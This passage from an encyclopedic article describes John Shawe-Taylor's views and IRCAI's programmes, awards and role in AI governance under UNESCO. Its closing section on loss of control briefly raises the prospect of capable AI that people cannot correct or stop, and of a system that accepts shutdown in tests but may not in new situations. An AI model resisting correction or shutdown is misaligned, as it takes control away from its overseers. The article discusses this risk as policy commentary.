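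His remedy was mainly to train people. He wanted African researchers to have resources, possibly computers, and also "the discipline of how to collect the data and set up the problem". He spoke of solving problems that people "have on the ground in Africa", though he did not quite say that local researchers should decide which problems matter. He thought that networks such as Deep Learning Indaba and Data Science Africa were taking the right approach to building a broad base of African researchers and practitioners. UNESCO's focus on Africa suited him, but he also wanted to work in other regions, and he had applied for British funding to build a cross-cultural education system with South American, Indian and African partners.

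The argument about data holds up better today than the one about computation. A small team can now adapt a model that someone else has trained at modest cost. But the model reflects the languages and assumptions of its original data, so the team still needs local examples to correct and test it. Shawe-Taylor's theory could help here, since his group's certificates compared most favourably with ordinary test sets when labelled examples were scarce. IRCAI's development programmes instead mostly train people, put them in touch with one another and publicise their work.

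### The Global Top 100

The Global Top 100 is a list of AI projects that serve the SDGs. IRCAI has published it for 2021, 2022 and 2025, and rates each project as outstanding, excellent, promising or early stage.

For the 2025 edition, IRCAI invited entries from companies, public agencies, university laboratories and non-profits in every UN region. They could submit anything from a research prototype to a product on sale, and could nominate themselves or someone else. A project had to have a strong AI component, make a measurable contribution to at least one SDG, follow ethical practices and show potential for tangible results by the end of 2025. IRCAI later moved the deadline from 1 October to 15 November, about six weeks before the end of the year.

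In the announcement of the results, Orlic and Polajnar (2026), in *Top 100 2025*, set out four groups of criteria:

| Criterion | What reviewers considered |
|---|---|
| AI and science | Whether the project depends on AI, with a proof of concept or a research paper to show its potential |
| SDGs | Effect on the relevant goals, measured with performance indicators, or systems that improve those indicators |
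| Business | Market need, the staying power of the product or service, and the team |
| Ethics | Transparency, privacy and accountability, or the technical and environmental sustainability of the model |

They also wrote that the revised framework puts more weight on whether a project can be transferred to other places and whether it measures its effect on the SDGs. They gave no scores or pass marks, so an outsider cannot tell whether a strong business plan can make up for a weak ethical case.

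According to IRCAI, the reviewers were members of its scientific committees, its journal's editorial board and its Business and Impact Council. IRCAI made the final decisions.

Selected projects receive a certificate, a digital badge, publicity and an entry in a report that goes to funders and international organisations. IRCAI promised the ten best projects a place at an international event, and offered the highest-rated advanced projects introductions to companies, public institutions, foundations and research sponsors. The call mentions no prize money. IRCAI (2025) had planned to make these introductions over six months, from October 2025 to March 2026, but it did not publish the results until 10 February, which left seven weeks for them unless it extended the period.

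Twelve projects come first in the results of IRCAI's *Top 100* (2026). One is Child Growth Monitor, a German smartphone app that analyses video of children aged six months to five years for signs of malnutrition. Another is uLearn, from Nigeria, which generates science and mathematics lessons in the country's indigenous languages. uLearn illustrates the gap in Western data that Shawe-Taylor described.

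IRCAI describes what each of these projects does but reports no measured results for any of them. Evaluating Child Growth Monitor would require knowing how often the app agrees with a health worker who weighs and measures the same child, and then whether more malnourished children get treatment where it is used. Zindi, which received a special mention, is the only project for which IRCAI gives the number of people reached. Its platform connects more than 90,000 learners with data science competitions and training, but IRCAI does not report how many of them found work or improved their skills.

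The three editions allow a rough comparison over time because some projects appear more than once. Briink, a German company that automates sustainability reporting, rose from promising in 2021 to excellent in 2022 and outstanding in 2025. A project to automate investment promotion at an Estonian government agency was rated early stage in all three. Amy.app, from New Zealand, fell from excellent to early stage between 2021 and 2022. Such a fall is odd for a rating that is partly about maturity, and may mean that the criteria or the reviewers changed. A rise shows only that reviewers came to think better of a project, not that being on the list helped it.

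### Education, African networks and climate start-ups

X5gon, Shawe-Taylor's European project on open education, has a harder task than an ordinary search engine, which matches pages to the words of a query, because the right lecture for a beginner may be useless to someone who already knows the basics. Shawe-Taylor told Synced that even advanced education systems had not worked out how to excite students. He thought that AI could analyse what a person needs in order to understand something new, and so help people keep learning after they have their certificates. Testing this would require comparing what learners remember after using such recommendations with what they remember after an ordinary search. He reported no such comparison in the interview.

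Shawe-Taylor is a trustee of the Knowledge 4 All Foundation, which works in the Global South. In 2019 he described a network for AI researchers and practitioners in sub-Saharan Africa, with money from Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public funder of research in developing countries. The network had by then held one workshop, in Nairobi. The UK National Commission for UNESCO describes a workshop of this kind, at which African and other researchers planned activities to support the continent's AI researchers and policymakers. Shawe-Taylor, an organiser, said he enjoyed seeing "the amazing things that are going on there", which fits his view that local communities were already doing much of the work.

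NAIXUS, IRCAI's network of research centres that apply AI to sustainable development, takes the same approach on a larger scale. Its African members held a meeting and a workshop in Accra on 8 and 9 September 2023, during the Deep Learning Indaba, to review progress and plan further work. Holding them there was sensible because many of the people they needed were already at the Indaba.

According to Orbicom, Shawe-Taylor and María Pérez-Ortiz led the development of UCL's master's degree in AI for sustainable development, which the computer science department launched in October 2022. Of these projects, the degree is closest to his ordinary work as a professor. Its effect will depend largely on where graduates go and what they build, which will take years to learn.

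The Compute for Climate Fellowship is the most commercial of the programmes. IRCAI and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, launched it in 2023 for start-ups with ideas for tackling climate change. It pays the full cost of a proof of concept, a small trial to show that an idea works, and provides mentoring and access to IRCAI's scientific expertise. It took on eight start-ups in November 2024 and 23 in July 2025. In September 2026, IRCAI (2026) announced a fourth edition for up to ten start-ups, with a special interest in extreme heat.

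This edition offers up to $2 million in AWS credits, or about $200,000 each if ten start-ups share the full amount. The credits are valuable to young companies that need heavy computation, and they address the shortage of computing power that Shawe-Taylor pointed to. But the companies can spend them only with AWS, and those that build their systems there may well stay on as paying customers.

### Do the programmes help?

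Most of the figures IRCAI publishes are counts. For example, the 2022 Top 100 included projects from 45 countries, and women led 38% of the projects. Two thirds of the projects contributed new datasets, which is more informative because other people can use a dataset. Even simple counts can differ between sources. GOV.SI reported that over 1,000 people from more than 50 countries registered for the 2021 launch, whereas the slides in IRCAI's *AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) list 1,083 people from 123 countries.

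These figures don't show what difference IRCAI made, because that depends on what would have happened without it. IRCAI could investigate this for the Top 100, since it also holds the applications it turned down. It could compare projects that narrowly made the list with those that narrowly missed it, and see whether the listed ones had raised more money or reached more users two years later. For the fellowship, Amazon quotes a participant who said that it had helped the company expand its technology in textile hubs and reduce waste and emissions. This is a useful example of what the programme can do, but it is one company's opinion, and Amazon chose to publish it as the sponsor.

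UNESCO's evaluation of IRCAI is the closest thing to an independent one. UNESCO's 2019 strategy requires independent experts to assess such a centre before renewal, according to Nigeria's delegation to UNESCO, which dealt with the procedure for a water centre. IRCAI passed, and the agenda for its anniversary, IRCAI's *UNESCO Chair celebration and launch* (2026), calls the evaluation "successful" but gives none of the findings. Under the agreement, UNESCO assesses only whether the centre contributes to UNESCO's programme and does what the agreement describes. A centre could do well on both and still have little effect on schools, clinics or farms. Jermol said at the anniversary that the next phase would focus on "measurable impact", which suggests that IRCAI sees the need for better evidence.

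IRCAI's *Programmes* page includes the idea of financing AI projects with social impact bonds. Under such a bond, private investors pay for a project and get their money back, with a return, only if it achieves agreed results. Someone would therefore have to measure those results before the investors were paid.

Corporate partners raise a different concern, often called "ethics washing". A company can gain a reputation for ethical AI by sponsoring the right institutions without changing how it behaves. According to IRCAI's 2025 slides, 160 of the 269 organisations it has links with are private companies. AWS supported the 2025 Top 100 and the fellowship, and an older version of IRCAI's *Team* page lists employees of AWS, IBM and Salesforce on the Business and Impact Council.

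The main safeguard in operation is the ethics criterion in the Top 100. IRCAI's slides also mention a verification programme that would include "validation of the ethicality of algorithms and data management", but describe no cases. Both safeguards apply to AI systems and how they handle data, not to the conduct of a sponsor or the independence of a reviewer.

At least two of the recognised organisations had links to IRCAI, so the independence of reviewers matters. The same older page lists someone from Briink on the Business and Impact Council, whose members review entries, and Briink later received the top rating. Zindi ran a competition with IRCAI and AWS in 2024 and 2025, shortly before its special mention. There is no sign of favouritism in either case, and both organisations may have deserved their ratings. The council member may also have left before 2025 or taken no part in the decision.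 But IRCAI's account of the selection process includes no rule on conflicts of interest. IRCAI could deal with much of the problem by publishing a rule that bars reviewers from judging their employers' entries, and by marking its own partners on the list.

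## His views on trustworthy AI and international governance

Shawe-Taylor gave his fullest public account of how AI should develop in an August 2019 interview with Synced. The sources for his later views are mainly event programmes and organisers' short summaries of his talks. IRCAI and UNESCO have published much more, but in their own names. His personal opinions are therefore clearest on the questions being discussed in 2019, before ChatGPT was released.

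### Human-centred AI

Human-centred AI is designed to increase what people can do rather than replace them. Shawe-Taylor told Synced that AI should be "empowering humans, not disempowering them". He thought that if machines made the decisions and people relaxed, people would be bored and unfulfilled. He wanted systems that make life more interesting and help people do what they already want to do. He hoped to avoid a world in which people had become like robots, "being run by other robots who are real robots".

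One of his own projects shows how this can work. In 2018 he published a method for predicting when and where people will need ambulances, which the UK National Commission for UNESCO lists among his research. The dispatcher still decides where to station ambulances, but can use the forecast to place them closer to the likely calls.

The principle is harder to apply where a machine makes better decisions than a person. Most patients would prefer the more accurate diagnosis, even if their doctor found it less satisfying to leave the diagnosis to a program. Shawe-Taylor's argument is about what makes life and work fulfilling, and it does not settle whether a person or a machine should make the decisions where accuracy matters most.

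He saw this approach as a European strength. He told Synced that interest in ethics was perhaps higher in Europe than in China or America, and he described HumanE AI, a European research initiative, as combining learning from data with logical reasoning. A program that reasons from explicit statements can, in principle, show which of them led to its answer. In an undated statement for the UK National Commission, he said that HumanE AI's focus on people matched his own ambition for AI, and that UNESCO could help promote it.

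### Bias and the limits of theory

In Shawe-Taylor's view, biased AI systems reflect biases that people already have but don't notice until a machine reproduces them. Suppose a company trains a program on its past hiring decisions. The program can judge the same 10,000 applications twice in minutes, once with men's names and once with women's, which no manager could do without remembering the first round. Any difference between the two sets of answers is easy to measure.

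Someone still has to run the comparison and choose the right groups. An audit that checks women and foreigners separately can miss discrimination against foreign women. IRCAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2025* describes a paper by Albaroudi, Mansouri and colleagues that deals with this problem in Saudi recruitment, where gender and nationality interact. Bias can also come from missing data, as Shawe-Taylor recognised when he complained that existing datasets were too Western.

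He expected researchers to find new ways to deal with bias as part of machine learning itself, though he thought "solving" was probably too strong a word. His Chair has since worked on the problem. The UK National Commission for UNESCO lists a study of bias against women and girls in three language models, GPT-2, ChatGPT and Llama 2, among the resources related to the Chair's work. It also credits the Chair with influential reports on the subject and with proposing policies to governments. The Chair is a team, so these are not necessarily Shawe-Taylor's own findings or proposals.

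He also wanted theory to catch up with deep learning and explain when it fails. His group's risk certificates provide only part of that explanation.

### Privacy law and jobs

Synced asked Shawe-Taylor whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018, would hurt innovation. He did not think so. He accepted that it might restrict some businesses, but saw this as more of a business problem than a research problem. The law also gave researchers a reason to build systems that respect privacy. Hospitals, for example, may want to train a shared model without pooling their patients' records, and researchers have to work out how. This is a good argument that regulation can steer research, but a weaker answer to concerns about the cost to a small company that has to comply before anyone has found a cheap method.

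Shawe-Taylor said that everyone gains if an employer replaces someone's job with a more interesting one and provides the training and resources to do it. He thought the main question was how quickly society could retrain people and create new jobs. He also wanted people to consider what they and AI could do together that neither could do before, not just the tasks AI could take over.

This argument depends mostly on the condition about speed. If AI takes over a task in two years and retraining takes three, the worker loses income in the meantime even if the new job is better. Faster AI progress makes his condition harder to meet, because the new job may change before the training is over. He did not say who should pay for the training or what should happen to people who cannot retrain.

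### Later talks

According to GOV.SI, Shawe-Taylor said at IRCAI's launch in March 2021 that the centre was already working with many international organisations and wanted to expand this cooperation. *Keynote speech by Professor John Shawe-Taylor* (2021), from July, was for an event on how AI and digital twins (computer models of physical objects) could help cut carbon emissions from construction. It relates more to his work on sustainable development than to his views on governance.

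He returned to HumanE AI in a video in November 2024. AI-on-Demand Platform's *John Shawe-Taylor* (2024) summarises his subject as using Europe's cultural diversity, creating shared experiences and bringing communities together. In February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris, he and the philosopher Vanessa Nurock organised a workshop on AI ethics and education for democracy. The IRCAI programme lists a joint opening by the two and his own talk, "Human-centric AI and Education".

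In December 2025 he gave a keynote at an Asia-Europe Foundation (ASEF) conference in Košice, Slovakia, for 32 academics and education experts from 18 countries. According to ASEF's *AI Skill Gaps, Ethics and Emerging Frameworks* (2025), he emphasised the role of universities, from early machine learning research to building ethical, inclusive and sustainable AI "ecosystems".

Education and the human-centred approach recur in his public work from 2019 to 2025. His emphasis appears to have moved from how a system should treat its user to what universities and research communities should do, although one-sentence summaries are weak evidence that he changed his mind. The summaries do not mention the GDPR or job losses, and there is no sign that he has changed his views on either.

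He has high hopes for education, which he told the UK National Commission was his "blue sky project". Some of his colleagues are more critical. The Paris programme included a talk by Jim Katz of Boston University on AI in education as a threat to the democratic imagination. Wayne Holmes and Kyungmee Lee hold another UNESCO Chair, on the ethics of AI and education. In May 2026 IRCAI celebrated that chair's first year with the launch of their handbook of critical studies on the subject.

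### The UNESCO Recommendation

The main international agreement behind IRCAI's work is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the organization's 193 member states adopted in November 2021. It is not legally binding. According to GOV.SI's *The path to AI is our helpful and welcome assistant* (2024), it runs to about 50 pages. It sets out values and principles for designing, developing and using AI, and proposes what governments should do to uphold them in areas such as education, culture, the environment, the economy and work.

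UNESCO offers two tools to put this into practice. The Readiness Assessment Methodology reviews a country's laws, strategies and institutions for AI and identifies gaps in the protection of, for example, human rights or the environment. The Ethical Impact Assessment examines an AI system, mainly to check whether the algorithm complies with the Recommendation and whether the public can get clear information about it.

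If a government wants to use AI to detect welfare fraud, a readiness assessment could show that the country has no regulator to investigate complaints. An impact assessment could show that the program wrongly flags people with irregular incomes and that they cannot find out why. A country needs both assessments because people must be able to challenge the mistakes that even a fair program can make, and a good regulator cannot make up for a badly designed program. By February 2024, about 50 countries were taking part in readiness assessments.

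In July 2020, while UNESCO was still drafting the text, IRCAI held an online consultation with Slovenia's education ministry. This was IRCAI's first joint work with UNESCO, according to the news agency STA. UNESCO had invited 23 other countries, including Albania, Belarus and Estonia, to nominate experts. IRCAI's *AI and Ethics* states that the centre also wrote the report on this consultation and helped to combine feedback from consultations in other regions. UNESCO later asked IRCAI to support an expert group on carrying out the Recommendation.

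At the 2021 launch, UNESCO's Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, thanked the IRCAI team for leading the regional consultation and said the centre had played an important role in drafting the Recommendation. The UK National Commission credits Shawe-Taylor himself with contributing but does not specify how. The documented work was collecting and organising other people's comments, which can influence a text because whoever summarises hundreds of comments decides which ones stand out. It does not make IRCAI or Shawe-Taylor the author of any particular principle.

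slovenia.si (2022) reports that IRCAI aimed to stay involved by becoming an "implementing body" of the Recommendation. This role would include training people, sharing knowledge and setting up international funding.

### "Ethical by design"

IRCAI uses the phrase "ethical by design" to mean building ethical requirements into an AI system while it is being made. In *AI and Ethics*, IRCAI commits itself to doing this in its own work and describes a working group, with Nurock as the contact, to put the commitment into practice. The group's first task is to advise on ethical questions in AI projects, including how to define "ethical by design", since IRCAI adopted the principle before settling exactly what it requires.

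The group is to develop the definition by moving between theory and practice, which IRCAI calls "reflective equilibrium", a term borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls. One starts with general principles and judgements about particular cases, and adjusts both until they fit together. For instance, a team might begin with the rule that a teaching program must never collect data on pupils' emotions, then find that the program needs to detect frustration to help a struggling child. The team could change the rule to allow this with consent, or decide that the benefit does not justify the intrusion.

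The group's other tasks are to study how best to teach policymakers and citizens about AI ethics, to write position statements and to oversee all IRCAI projects, partnerships and funding bids. IRCAI suggests subjects for the statements such as information bubbles, accidents with self-driving cars and AI that takes power away from teachers. The oversight is meant to prevent "ethics washing", and because it covers partnerships, it could address the concern about IRCAI's corporate sponsors. But IRCAI describes the group as a proposal and gives no example of a project or partner that it has turned down.

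Digital Watch's *Ethical AI* (2026) reports that Tawfik Jelassi of UNESCO used the same phrase in February 2026, arguing that systems should be "ethical by design" rather than corrected afterwards. He also said that people trust ethical systems more and adopt them more widely. Early changes often take less work, too. A team can decide in an afternoon not to collect a sensitive item of data, but removing its influence from a finished model may mean retraining the model.

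### The Global Forums

UNESCO holds a Global Forum on the Ethics of AI to discuss how countries are applying the Recommendation. Slovenia hosted the second one at Brdo pri Kranju on 5 and 6 February 2024, with more than 600 participants from nearly 70 countries. On the first day, officials from countries such as Senegal, Chile and the United States described how ready their countries were for AI. Jamaica's representative said three members of the country's AI working group were under 30. UNESCO also presented an observatory, developed with the Alan Turing Institute and the International Telecommunication Union, to collect these assessments and examples of good practice.

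Several speakers shared Shawe-Taylor's concern about unequal resources. In GOV.SI's *Artificial Intelligence is not a digital Aristotle* (2024), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences observed that AI is hardly used in work on poverty, hunger and water because it brings in little profit there. Zeng also recommended that each country develop generative AI from its own data and in its own language. Inma Martinez of the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative of governments and experts, wanted states to invest in universities, which cannot compete with private companies on their own.

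Shawe-Taylor's role in the forum is unclear. The two GOV.SI reports and the Slovenian Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Humanity 5.0 without neglect is our biggest and most difficult challenge* (2024) name dozens of speakers and officials, but not him.

IRCAI had a clearer role at the third forum, held in Bangkok from 24 to 27 June 2025. It ran a call for papers with UNESCO, which led to a research workshop with 36 papers, 12 of which received awards or honourable mentions. Nancy Kwangwa, a librarian at the Women's University in Africa, won one of the first prizes for a study of a training programme that taught students and staff how AI works and how to avoid plagiarism and overdependence. A team from Thailand tested an app that reminds older people to take their medicines, and reported 9.3% fewer missed doses.

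Another of the 12 papers described Brazil's AI observatory, and one of its seven authors was João Pita Costa, a senior researcher at IRCAI. The paper may well have deserved its prize, but an organiser that honours its own staff should explain who judged the papers. IRCAI's *UNESCO publishes official proceedings from the Global Forum* (2026) announced in January that UNESCO had published the 36 abstracts as official proceedings. IRCAI's account of the workshop and its prizes does not mention Shawe-Taylor.

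UNESCO, IRCAI and a Saudi centre for AI research and ethics planned the 2026 forum for 14 to 17 September in Riyadh. IRCAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2026* (2026) invited researchers to examine critically what countries had done with the Recommendation in its first five years. The editorial board consisted of James Wright, an AI ethics researcher, and IRCAI's Davor Orlić. In April 2026, IRCAI also took part in a UNESCO meeting to prepare for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, due in Geneva that July (IRCAI, 2026). IRCAI's role in governance is therefore better documented than that of its director, Shawe-Taylor.

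### Voluntary principles and powerful companies

Critics can object that a non-binding text does not constrain the companies that build the most powerful AI. Those companies answer to investors and national laws, and the Recommendation is addressed mainly to states. The United States, where many of the companies are based, was not a member of UNESCO when UNESCO's members adopted it. It rejoined in 2023 and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

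Elon University's *Majority fears the evolution of AI by 2030* (2021) presents the views of 602 experts whom the university and the Pew Research Center consulted in 2020. Most doubted that AI design would focus more on the common good by 2030, citing companies' competition for profit, governments' pursuit of control, and the difficulty of defining and enforcing ethical behaviour. They were not a random sample, and their forecasts are not evidence about the Recommendation, which did not yet exist, but the incentives they described remain.

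UNESCO has sought support from companies. At the 2024 forum its Assistant Director-General, Gabriela Ramos, asked businesses to work together on a common framework, which would also benefit innovation. Eight technology companies signed an agreement there to build more ethical AI in line with UNESCO's recommendations, according to STA's *Major tech companies commit to UNESCO framework for ethical AI* (2024). STA names three of them, Microsoft, Mastercard and Lenovo, of which only Microsoft is a leading AI developer. If Jelassi is right that ethical systems win more users, companies have a commercial reason to keep such promises, but only where customers can recognise an ethical system and have a real choice. His argument does not apply where the less ethical product is cheaper or more capable.

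A stronger reply is that voluntary principles can lead to binding laws. According to Yomna Omran of Egypt's communications ministry, whose paper won a first prize in Bangkok, the country combines a voluntary charter with a data protection law and planned AI legislation, and UNESCO's readiness assessment supports this work. In countries without AI laws, the Recommendation may therefore matter more as a guide for lawmakers than as a rule for companies. Even with binding laws, a single country may have little power over a developer based elsewhere.

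Shawe-Taylor's remarks on the GDPR also point towards binding rules. The GDPR could influence research because companies had to obey it. He has not said whether he wants equally strict laws for the most powerful AI systems, but his example is a better argument for such laws than for voluntary principles.

Some people at the 2024 forum thought governance was already too concerned with rules. Fadi Daou of Globethics, an ethics organisation, argued that it should mainly set strategy and mobilise resources (Globethics, *Presenting Inclusive AI for a Better Future at UNESCO Global Forum*, 2024). IRCAI's training, networks and awards fit this view. They help people who want to build ethical AI, but they don't give anyone power over companies that don't want to.

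### Loss of control

The second objection is that work on bias and development neglects the risk that people will lose control of AI and be unable to correct or stop it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that human extinction would be so catastrophic that the risk needs special attention even if experts disagree about its probability. He also wanted much more attention given to threats to democracy and human rights, which shows that people can take both kinds of risk seriously. Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* reports that more than 850 public figures, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, signed a statement urging a slowdown in the development of AI far more capable than people.

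The objection has some force against IRCAI and UNESCO. The 12 papers honoured in Bangkok deal with subjects such as education, national policies, older people and recruitment. Going by IRCAI's descriptions, none is about keeping control of very capable systems. The call for the 2026 forum does mention "agentic AI", systems that carry out tasks on their own. In it, UNESCO and its partners wrote that such developments had shown how urgent and far-sighted the Recommendation was, but had also raised new questions.

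Shawe-Taylor appears to have made no public statement on extinction risk, a pause in AI development or superintelligence. His 2019 remark about people run by robots comes closest, but it concerned people who hand over their decisions and lead duller lives. Someone could share that concern and still think people will always be able to switch the machines off.

By September 2026, IRCAI had announced an international research agenda for "ethical by design" AI, which the headline on its news page presents as a response to the global debate on AI safety. The entry refers to calls by leading technology executives, but it does not name an author, set out the research, or link the agenda to Shawe-Taylor personally.

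Building requirements in from the start makes particular sense for this risk, because nobody can correct a system they no longer control, whereas a company can fix a biased hiring program after complaints. But it is hard to check that a system meets the requirements. A developer can train a system to accept being shut down and see it do so in a thousand tests, without knowing what it will do in a situation unlike any of them. Shawe-Taylor's call for a theory of when deep learning fails applies to this problem, but the guarantees that he and his colleagues have proved cover new cases only if they come from the same source as the old ones.
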